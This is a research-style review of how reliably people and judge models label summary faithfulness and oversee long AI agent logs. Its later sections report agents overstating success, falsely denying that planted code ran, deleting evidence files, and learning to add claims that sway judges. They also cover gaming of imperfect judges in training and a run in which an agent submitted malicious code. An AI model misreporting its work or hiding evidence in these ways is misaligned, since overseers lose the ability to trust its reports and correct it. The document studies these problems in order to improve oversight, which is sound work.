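Before choosing annotators, Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four from Upwork judge each summary as a whole. A summary passed with a group if at least three of its four workers accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The paper's text gives 45% as the share the researchers themselves passed, but its results table gives 55% for their final labels. Since 45% is also the share they finally marked as unfaithful, the text may have the two figures reversed. By either figure, the researchers were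 the strictest group.

The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, so they caught at most three of the 60 unfaithful ones. They would still have agreed with each other most of the time. Two people who each accept 97% of summaries at random agree on 94% of them, with a kappa of about zero.

Careless workers sometimes reject too much. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 workers from Prolific, another recruitment site, marked errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. All had approval ratings above 90% and could earn a bonus by passing two attention checks. Only 24% passed, and many of the workers marked too many errors.

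### Estimating how many errors remain

When two checkers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes the method that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975. Suppose a text contains *N* errors, and that one proofreader catches each with probability *p* and another with probability *q*. They will find about *a* = *pN* and *b* = *qN* errors. If they work independently, about *c* = *pqN* errors will be on both lists. The unknown probabilities then cancel out:

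*ab* / *c* = (*pN* × *qN*) / *pqN* = *N*

In Subbiah and colleagues' study, the sentence protocol flagged 35 summaries and the experts flagged 43, with 24 in common. The protocol therefore flagged 56% of the summaries the experts did. If the 35 summaries it flagged are also 56% of all the unfaithful ones, the total is about 63 (35 × 43 / 24).

Together, the two protocols had found 54 errors (35 + 43 − 24), so the formula implies that they missed about nine. The suggestion protocol then found six more. With numbers this small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 54 to 71, even if the assumptions hold. Klazar proves that the formula is usually accurate when the proofreaders are independent and there are many errors, but the proof's guarantee is too loose to be useful for only 60 errors.

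Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) applies a related method to databases that many crowd workers have checked. If most new reports concern errors that other workers have already found, few errors probably remain.

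The formula assumes that the two checkers catch errors independently, but in practice some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a text has 60 plain errors, which each checker catches 80% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which each catches 20% of the time. Each checker finds 56 errors (48 plain and 8 subtle), and about 40 are on both lists. The formula gives 56 × 56 / 40, or about 78, although there are 100 errors. Together the checkers have found 72, so the estimate accounts for only 6 of the 28 they missed. An error that neither checker could notice has no effect on the estimate.

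This could also be true of the story summaries. The other two pairs of protocols give estimates of 60 and 61, using only the confirmed errors from the suggestion protocol. These estimates are close, but they would also be close if all three protocols had missed the same subtle errors. Two protocols can also flag the same summary for different reasons, which may inflate the overlaps and lower the estimates further.

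False alarms push the estimate up instead. Counting all 65 flags from the suggestion protocol raises the estimate from 60 to 78, because the overlap with the sentence protocol stays at 29. Ecologists have the same problem when a faulty genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

Checkers who look for different things also make the estimate too high. The same paper describes an attempt to count citations using two automatic lists, one of citations by label and one of citations by name. Authors need to cite a result in only one of these ways, so few citations were on both lists. A faithfulness study would have this problem if one person checked figures and another checked quotations. But if both checkers look for every kind of error and someone confirms their flags, the estimate is more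 likely to be too low than too high.

### One false sentence in a good summary

Checkers may also find an error and pass the summary anyway. *Reading Subtext* hints at this, since writers later marked errors in summaries they had given the top mark for faithfulness. *Averaging Bias* tests whether labels for whole summaries follow the strict rule. If one of three sentences is false, the strict rule scores the summary 0, while averaging the sentence verdicts gives 0.67. A checker who goes by the overall impression might well pass the summary.

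The four benchmarks in the study did not have human verdicts for every sentence, so five open models judged the sentences. The researchers took the minimum (the strict rule) and the average of each model's verdicts, and calculated how strongly each result correlated with the whole-summary label. If the sentence verdicts were perfect and people followed the strict rule, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the average would not.

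The models' mistakes complicate this test, because one wrong verdict can change the minimum but barely changes the average. The researchers therefore calculated how inaccurate a model could be before the average would outperform the minimum even if people followed the strict rule. They estimated the models' actual error rates by labelling 492 sentences themselves.

For each benchmark, they also reviewed up to 25 summaries that it labelled as faithful but in which all five models had rejected the same sentence or sentences.

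| Benchmark | Models for which the average matched better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence that all five rejected | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The manual check shows that some summaries with positive labels contain errors. One said that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said they were six games away from the title. Averaging may not be why these summaries were labeled positive. HaluEval assumed that the published reference summaries were faithful, and nobody judged them. Some of the confirmed errors are stray text from a website.

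AggreFact-Other has problems too. In the sample the researchers labelled by hand, 54% of its sentences were unclear or fragments. As with AggreFact-CNN, the benchmark's makers had already used the strict rule to combine judgments of sentences or smaller parts of a text into many of its labels.

The models may also make too many errors for the test to be valid. For AggreFact-CNN, a model must get fewer than 17.5% of sentences wrong. The five models' estimated error rates are 12% to 16%, but their 95% ranges all extend above 20%. The paper states that the ranges lie below the limit, but its table contradicts this.

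Missed errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose people intend to apply the strict rule but overlook each false sentence 40% of the time. They will accept 40% of summaries with one false sentence, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three. Their labels will tend to follow the share of faithful sentences even though nobody is averaging. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge each sentence and the summary as a whole.

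Whichever explanation is right, the remedy is to collect verdicts on smaller units and let a program apply the strict rule. Even single sentences may be too large. The researchers repeated the test with 10,270 human-labelled sentences, splitting each into about five claims. The average across claims matched those labels better for all five models on both datasets. Of 20 suspicious sentences the researchers checked by hand, nine contained a real error, such as the wrong number for a city resolution in an otherwise correct sentence.

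### Mistakes and real ambiguity

Some disagreements have no right answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstanding of the instructions. Other disagreements come from real ambiguity, and better training won't remove them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or replacing annotators who don't follow the instructions, and rewriting instructions that leave the answer open. Neither remedy helps if the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

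It is hard to tell mistakes from ambiguity by looking at disagreement alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used judge models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks, which five of the paper's authors then reviewed. The reviewers agreed on 52.4% of these cases, and the paper calls the rest potentially ambiguous. But Subbiah and colleagues' experts started with a similar level of agreement and settled every case through discussion, except for a few stories they removed as too ambiguous. Much of their disagreement must have come from details that one person noticed and another missed, although people can also talk each other into a wrong answer.

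*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) finds that annotators were about nine times as likely to mislabel an item if it was ambiguous. However, the paper identifies ambiguous items from the annotators' own labels, so the figure is partly circular.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* tackles the problem by giving unclear cases labels of their own. Its benchmark, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, mostly of short news and encyclopedia passages. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and looked again at any label that one of five models disputed. They used two labels for unclear cases:

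- **Out-Dependent:** The document alone doesn't support the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. One article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket, and the summary says that he won the Masters six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket can confirm this.
- **Ambiguous:** The sentence or the document has two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts. One summary says that a factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, but the document doesn't say that the move did.

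About 74% of the sentences are faithful, 15% are unfaithful, 9% are Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% are ambiguous. The treatment of outside knowledge therefore matters much more here than ambiguous wording. Counting Out-Dependent sentences as unfaithful raises the error rate from 15% to 24%. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences are unfaithful and another 16% are Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

Without these categories, annotators can agree on a verdict that the document doesn't justify. In an earlier benchmark, all the annotators accepted a summary that mentioned the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, although the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. They also all rejected a sentence about a jet shot down after it "ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace". The article said that, according to Turkey, the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". VeriGray treats this case as ambiguous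 because "its" could refer to more than one country.

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, found far more ambiguity in summaries of meetings. Professional linguists looked for sentences whose reasonable readings would lead to different verdicts, and two experts made the final decisions. They marked 131 of 770 sentences (17%) as ambiguous, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.73. In an example from the news, a summary refers to "President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit", which could mean that Trump commented on both or that his comments and Brexit were separate developments.

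Much of the gap between 17% and less than 1% probably comes from the definitions. Koupaee and colleagues' categories include differences in wording, such as "fishing boat" for "converted trawler", and sentences that require an inference. VeriGray labels those sentences as faithful if the document implies them. Spoken meetings may also be less clear than news articles. Annotators therefore need rules for identifying ambiguity, just as they do for faithfulness.

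Removing the ambiguous sentences raised the balanced accuracy of three judging methods by 6 to 8 percentage points. Agreement between the methods and the human labels also rose, from an alpha of about 0.52 to between 0.65 and 0.71. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings. But ambiguous sentences are harder than average, so a judge would probably score better without them even if every label were right.

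### Ways to combine verdicts

When checkers disagree, a study needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and each rule trades misses against false alarms. Suppose three people check 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unfaithful. Each person catches an average of 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the faithful claims. The table compares two cases. In the first, all errors are equally hard to find. In the second, half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and 25% of the subtle ones.

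| Rule | Errors found, all equally hard | Errors found, half of them subtle | Faithful claims rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 65 | 57 | 7 |
| Union (any one objection) | 94 | 79 | 128 |
| Union, then adjudication | 89 | 75 | 13 |

The last row assumes that an adjudicator reviews every flagged claim, confirming 95% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms.

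A majority vote removes most of the false alarms. However, when some errors are subtle, it finds fewer errors than a single checker does, because the others usually outvote the one person who notices a subtle error. The union finds the most errors, but more than half of the claims it rejects are faithful.

An adjudicator who reviews only disagreements can remove most of those false alarms but never sees the errors that all three checkers missed, about 21 in the second case. A study that sends disagreements to an adjudicator should also send a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, much as lawyers sample the documents they have discarded.

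Subbiah and colleagues' labels show the same pattern. Combining the sentence and expert protocols finds 54 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Adding every flag from the suggestion protocol finds all 60 but also brings in the 15 false alarms. Requiring two of the three protocols to agree removes these false alarms but finds only 48 of the unfaithful summaries. Subbiah and colleagues recommend sentence or claim verdicts when precision matters most, and a protocol like the one with suggestions when coverage matters most, if someone then filters out the false errors. Written explanations help with the filtering because they show the reviewer whether two people objected to the same thing.

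Taking the union of checkers' flags can produce false alarms even when the checkers are experts. SummEval, a collection of news summaries, has scores from three experts, and a widely used version of it counts a summary as unfaithful if any of the three gave it less than full marks for consistency. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, two people re-examined 100 of that version's labels that at least one of two models disputed. Both models classified 29 of the summaries labelled unfaithful as faithful, and the reviewers agreed with them on 21. Both models also reported an error in 34 summaries labelled faithful, and the reviewers agreed on all 34.

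So the rule seems to have produced false alarms without preventing misses. However, the reviewers could see the models' reasons, which can also persuade people of errors that don't exist. They also looked only at disputed labels, so these results don't give an error rate for the whole collection.

An explicit "ambiguous" label prevents a different mistake. When a claim has two reasonable readings, a vote records one as the truth, and a judge model that chooses the other is marked wrong. Setting such claims aside avoids this, but annotators can also use the label to avoid a difficult decision, which may leave a real error out of the count. One safeguard is to require annotators to write out both readings. The study can then report a range, such as 15% to 24% for VeriGray, instead of a single number that depends on an unstated convention.

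### From short documents to long ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts. The SummEval articles average 359 words, less than half as long as the Reddit stories. People can overlook the same error in a document of any length, but long documents give checkers more ways to be wrong together.

Checkers can agree on wrong verdicts because they share a search tool. If two checkers use the same tool and neither reads further, both will reject every supported claim whose evidence the tool misses. The sentence protocol's main weakness with short stories was missed errors, but with long documents, checkers may also agree in marking many supported claims as errors.

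*LongNovel* reports high agreement, 0.902, on summaries of texts as long as 100,000 tokens. But its two annotators saw each flawed summary next to a clean version, which makes a planted error much easier to notice, and the paper reports that the design also filtered out ambiguous cases. People checking an ordinary summary have no clean version to compare it with, so the result doesn't show how well they would agree or how many errors they would both miss.

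If people do average across claims, they should be more lenient with long summaries. One false claim out of three lowers the average to 0.67, but one out of 24 lowers it only to 0.96. DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries of the four benchmarks, gave a mixed result, so the evidence doesn't clearly support this prediction. People should also be more likely to overlook a false claim in a longer summary, though, and judging claims one at a time reduces both problems.

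Longer documents could make ambiguity more or less common. A sentence that is ambiguous in one chapter, such as the request for a lady's hand in *Pride and Prejudice*, may be clear to someone who has read the next. A checker who has read only an excerpt may therefore call a claim ambiguous when the full book resolves it. For long documents, "I found two reasonable readings" and "I didn't find the evidence" should be separate labels.

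Using several protocols on books would be expensive. Subbiah and colleagues used nine checkers for each summary. Nine readers for each of 26 books would cost about $72,500 instead of $5,200, at the rates Kim and colleagues paid plus $110 per reader to read each novel.

A cheaper option is to hire a second reader for only a few of the books and use capture-recapture to estimate the number of errors. For five books, this would cost about $1,550 and cover about 600 claims. If 50 of those claims are unfaithful and each reader independently catches 60% of them, the estimate will usually be within about nine of the true number. But two people who have read the same novel will probably forget some of the same minor scenes, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate, even after someone has confirmed the readers' flags.

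## Overseeing agents that act on large contexts

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs or sending emails. When it finishes, it usually writes a report for the person who assigned the task. The source document for that report is the agent log, the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did.

Such logs can be far longer than a novel. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper, delegating parts of the work to other agents 79 times. The run generated almost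 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 700 hours to read at the novels' ratio of tokens to words.

A checker also has more to judge than with a summary, because the agent may have changed something in the world. A wrong action can do damage before anyone reads the report.

### Three labels for one task

Suppose a company has an agent review 400 supplier contracts and cancel any that the company no longer uses and can leave without a fee. The agent cancels three and reports that it reviewed all 400 and that only these three met the conditions.

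The first label marks whether the report matches the log. If the agent opened only 380 of the files, the report is unfaithful, even if all three cancellations were right.

A separate label records whether the material justified the action. The agent may have read a clause that allows cancellation and sent the notice, as it reported, but if a schedule at the back of the contract sets an exit fee, the cancellation was wrong. The label also depends on whether "the material" means what the agent read or what it should have read. An agent that never opened a later amendment may have reasoned correctly from incomplete evidence. A better search would fix that mistake, but it wouldn't help an agent that read the amendment and ignored it.

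The third label is whether the agent left out something important. It may not have mentioned that a supplier disputed the notice, or may have overlooked a fourth contract it should have cancelled.

These labels take very different amounts of time to produce. A script can count the opened files in seconds, although someone must decide whether opening a file amounts to reviewing it. If the contracts average 5,000 words, reading the three cancelled ones takes about an hour. Confirming that none of the others met the conditions means reading nearly all 400, which takes about 140 hours.

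### Reports that go beyond the log

Most evidence on the first label comes from coding agents, because the public collection SWE-chat contains logs of real sessions between developers and such agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from it. One researcher compared each report with its log and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

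They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. The contract agent would make the same kind of mistake if it emailed a cancellation notice and reported the contract as cancelled when the contract requires notice by post.

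Yang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports. Their published rates imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims were unfaithful. When they just asked the model to find them, it caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. A detector that used the same model with guidance on the known types of error caught 421 and raised 42. These figures count only errors that the researchers had labelled, so the true miss rate may be higher.

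The errors were also concentrated in certain reports. About a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, and each report had nearly six claims on average, so well over half of the reports would have contained an error if errors were spread at random. A checker who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that report.

A weaker judge did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on claims from the same collection, though its claims were harder, so the results aren't directly comparable. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They labelled 99 of these by hand and found no support in the log for 63, of which the model had accepted 37. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files, not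 run them. Cohen's kappa between the model and the hand labels was 0.19, so they drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of the error rate.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured omissions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to 9% of the actions. Most of these omissions are harmless, because readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened. However, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A useful omission label would record whether the report mentions these hard-to-undo actions.

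Agents can also leave problems they noticed out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file replaces a standard code library. In 74% of the trials in which the planted code ran, the agent expressed awareness of the risk at some point, but most final reports didn't mention it. In some reports, the agent falsely denied that the code had run. Agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the file showing that it had run, and only an independent record of the file system preserved the evidence. A checker therefore needs a log that the agent can't edit.

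### How people label whole logs

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked every error they found in 148 logs, with its location, type and evidence. The raw files average 287,000 tokens for research questions and 617,000 for programming tasks. Annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per log, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours. At an ordinary pace, reading an average file would take about 16 hours for a research question and 33 for a programming task, so the annotators can't have read every word, although raw logs contain a lot of formatting and probably much repetition.

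Reviewers checked 63 logs and changed the labels of 62 steps, or 5% to 6% of the total, which Deshpande and colleagues describe as high agreement. But most steps contain no errors. At the collection's overall rates, these logs would have about 360 faulty steps, so the reviewers changed about one label for every six faulty steps.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts look through 184 failed runs for the decisive error, the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, which the log doesn't record. The researchers also left out most runs from one test set because the logs were too long to annotate easily,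 so the labels are weaker evidence about long runs.

People agree more readily on whether an agent succeeded. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts judge 1,302 runs by web agents. Two datasets from 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, cover agents that operate phones and computers. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the critical error in long failed runs.

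| Source | Question | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Did the web agent succeed? | 89% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the phone agent succeed? | 88% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the computer agent complete the whole task? | 89% to 99% (kappa 0.77 to 0.88) |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | At which step did the critical error occur? | Kappa 0.67 |

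The last figure would probably be lower for an ordinary set of logs, because it covers only the 86 runs where at least two of three annotators chose the same step.

Judging an agent's reasoning seems harder still. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run without seeing a judge model's labels. They agreed reasonably well with the model about errors of fact and procedure, but only slightly about errors of logic. In the contract task, two checkers would probably agree on whether the agent sent a notice, but might well disagree on whether a clause justified sending it.

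Some newer datasets rely on models for most of their gold labels. For *ReCast* (2026), three judge models voted on the cause of failure in 1,496 runs, and people reviewed only the 384 runs without a majority. The reviewers would not have seen mistakes that two or three models shared. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a separate instance of Claude for each log and labelled 96 logs within its budget. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report that two models gave the same label 91% of the time (kappa 0.82). That is similar to how well people agree on whether a run succeeded, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

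The early results for judge models were poor. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified both the location and the type of only 11% of the errors in *TRAIL*. The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the responsible agent 54% of the time and the decisive step 14%. None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed as successful had failed. Some judges accepted the agent's account even when it was wrong. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this as fact.

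Newer judges appear less biased, at least when given a whole run. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, such a judge disagreed with people on 148 criteria, and was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. A judge that processed the steps separately agreed with people less often, mainly because it was more lenient.

### Tests, receipts and citations

Actions may be easier to check than prose because they leave evidence that a program can examine. A test passes or fails, and a mail server records whether it delivered a message. Developers can also require an agent to cite the clause that justifies each cancellation.

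This works well for claims about events. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, matching rules alone settled 45% of the claims, for instance by searching the log for a named file. In the contract task, a script could match three delivery receipts to the three suppliers. Rules can also be more precise than judge models. Of the web runs that passed the official rule-based checks, 84% had succeeded. But the checks passed only 56% of the successful runs, partly because they required exact wording. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had put the name of a national park in a full sentence. This strictness distorts a benchmark score, but it is often preferable before an irreversible action, since a false rejection only causes a delay.

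Tests and receipts are weaker evidence for claims about outcomes. The 225 passing tests didn't show that the changes had reached the right repository. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze the next time the user tried it. A receipt shows that a supplier received a notice, but not that the contract allowed the company to cancel. A cited clause can be genuine even though a schedule 40 pages later overrides it.

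Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name the version it concerns, the conditions of each check, and what remains unchecked. But requiring direct evidence for every claim can be too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, their detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because that installation normally creates the file.

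### Which logs people read

Organisations that test agents produce far more logs than their staff can read. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes thousands of logs, each dozens of pages long. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute examined 6,390 logs for refusals, faulty tool use and other problems. Even at 24 pages each, those logs would total more than 150,000 pages.

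Evaluators therefore use models to scan the logs. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, describes similar tools in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. A scanner can cover every log, but someone still has to check a random sample of the logs it did not flag, as lawyers do with the documents they discard unread.

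*Transect*, a tool developed mainly at the AI Security Institute, links its labels to the relevant steps of the log so a person can look them up. A second model can review labels with low confidence or low agreement, along with a random selection of others. However, the tool classifies delegated work by the instructions an agent received, which may differ from what the agent did. This matters in the research run, where delegated work accounted for 89% of the tokens.

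A serious event can justify a much fuller review. During one evaluation, an alert led staff at the AI Security Institute to a run in which an agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the full set with automated scanning and expert reading.

### Checking before the action

Checking a random sample of the agent's decisions can help estimate how often it misreads a contract, but is unlikely to catch a single wrong cancellation. A checker who reads 40 of the 400 contracts at random has only a 10% chance of reading the one that was wrongly cancelled.

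It is better to select actions for checking by their consequences than at random. In the SWE-chat sessions, a random sample of 1,000 actions would include about three of the commands that are hard to undo. A script can list all 1,148 of them. At five minutes each, checking these commands would take 96 hours, while checking every action would take nearly 30,000. But a script finds only what matches its patterns, so it could miss an email that cancels a contract, which looks much like any other email. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the agent cancel contracts only through a dedicated tool that waits for approval.

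A check is worth making if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss if nobody catches it > cost of the check

Reading one 5,000-word contract takes 21 minutes, which costs $35 at $100 an hour. Suppose the agent is wrong about 2% of the contracts and the reader catches 60% of its errors. If a wrong cancellation costs $50,000, reading the contract first saves $600 on average. If wrongly keeping a contract costs $2,000, reading it saves only $24. The company should therefore have someone read all three contracts that the agent wants to cancel, for $105, and only a sample of the other 397, which would cost about $13,900 to read in full. Reading the sample can still reveal errors that nobody expected and helps the company check whether the assumed 2% is realistic.

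The reader must make this check before the agent sends the notice. A later check still gives an accurate label but may not save the contract. The reader should read the whole contract, since the clause the agent cites may not be the only relevant one, and someone should search the other files for amendments. Reading the contract before reading the agent's argument also reduces the risk of over-reliance on the agent.

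Yang and colleagues also recommend matching the depth of a check to the decision that depends on it. In their examples, a wrong count left the rest of a comparison usable, but a false statement that a merged code change included a new fix could have led a developer to rely on a fix that wasn't there.

Judge models can help find consequential actions if people can tolerate many false alarms. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge whether web agents had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, one version caught 71% of the runs that experts had marked. Only 7% of its flags were correct, so people would have to check about 14 flagged runs to find each real problem. That may be acceptable for contract cancellations, but not for every click. The judge also missed 29% of the marked runs, so it couldn't replace an approval step.

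### Summaries that agents write for themselves

An agent on a long task can run out of room for its earlier work. Many systems then replace the agent's working text with a summary, which is called context compaction. This happened eight times in the research run that Pilditch and colleagues describe. After compaction, the agent relies on the summary unless it goes back to the original documents.

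An agent can therefore act on a false entry. Suppose the contract agent reads only the first ten pages of contract 88 and writes in its summary that there is no exit fee. Two hundred contracts later, it cancels contract 88 for that reason. A checker who reads only the later part of the log will think the cancellation was justified. The checker has to trace the claim back to the original text, as with the imagined marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

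*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives evidence that such entries matter. It examined 29 sets of instructions for writing these summaries and found that most call for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no source in what the agent's tools had returned, and most failed runs followed a specific entry in the summary. The paper's remedy is a judge model that removes entries whose information came from neither the tools nor the previous summary. This should remove many unsupported entries, but if the judge misses an error once, that error can pass later checks because the previous summary now counts as its source.

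A summary can also omit something important, such as an instruction to ask the legal team before cancelling anything. *Slipstream* (2026) criticises existing faithfulness measures for treating all facts as equally important, and instead checks whether the agent behaves as it would have without compaction. This catches missing information better, but an agent that was already making a mistake would pass by continuing to make it. *CompactionRL* (2026) has a judge model score faithfulness and usefulness separately, each from 0 to 5, and cite evidence from the log for every score.

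The practical harm from compaction is less clear. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four leading models on three sets of long tasks. None consistently beat the default summary, even when the agent could look up its full earlier context in a file. Lost details may therefore matter little in those tasks, but in the contract task a single forgotten sentence could cause a wrong cancellation. Instructions are usually short, so developers can copy them word for word into each new context.

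### What training rewards

Faithfulness labels can also shape how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the judge misses 40% of false claims at random, each false claim still lowers the expected score. If it always misses one kind of false claim, training doesn't discourage that kind, and encourages it if such claims make the work look better.

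Suppose the contract agent has read only 380 files. If it reports this, it scores 0.5. If it claims to have read all 400, it scores 1 when the judge accepts the claim and 0 when the judge catches it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge caught 41% of the unsupported claims in the hand-labelled sample. At that rate, the false report scores 0.59 on average, so training would favour it. With the 87% recall of Yang and colleagues' detector, it scores only 0.13. Even that detector might catch nearly every wrong count but miss most claims about untested conditions, and the agent would then learn to avoid only the wrong counts.

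Developers also train agents on runs that a judge has passed. If the judge's precision is 70%, three in ten of these runs are failures that the agent learns to imitate. Lù and colleagues give this as a reason not to train agents with the judges they tested, although they didn't train an agent to measure the effect.

Yang and colleagues cite two cases in which models learned to add claims that could sway a judge. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a judge rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant began to append statements that its own answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers added a principle against this. In another experiment they cite, a version of GPT-4 was harder to fool. Fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of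 the comparisons it judged. None of these cases involved reports on long agent logs, so they don't show how large the problem would be there.

Better detectors may not be enough, because an agent trained against an imperfect detector could learn to evade it. Penalising only false claims also makes a very short report the safest one. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting. For the contract agent, the sentence "I cancelled three contracts" is faithful to the log, but a good scoring method would also have to account for whether the report mentions the 20 files the agent never opened.
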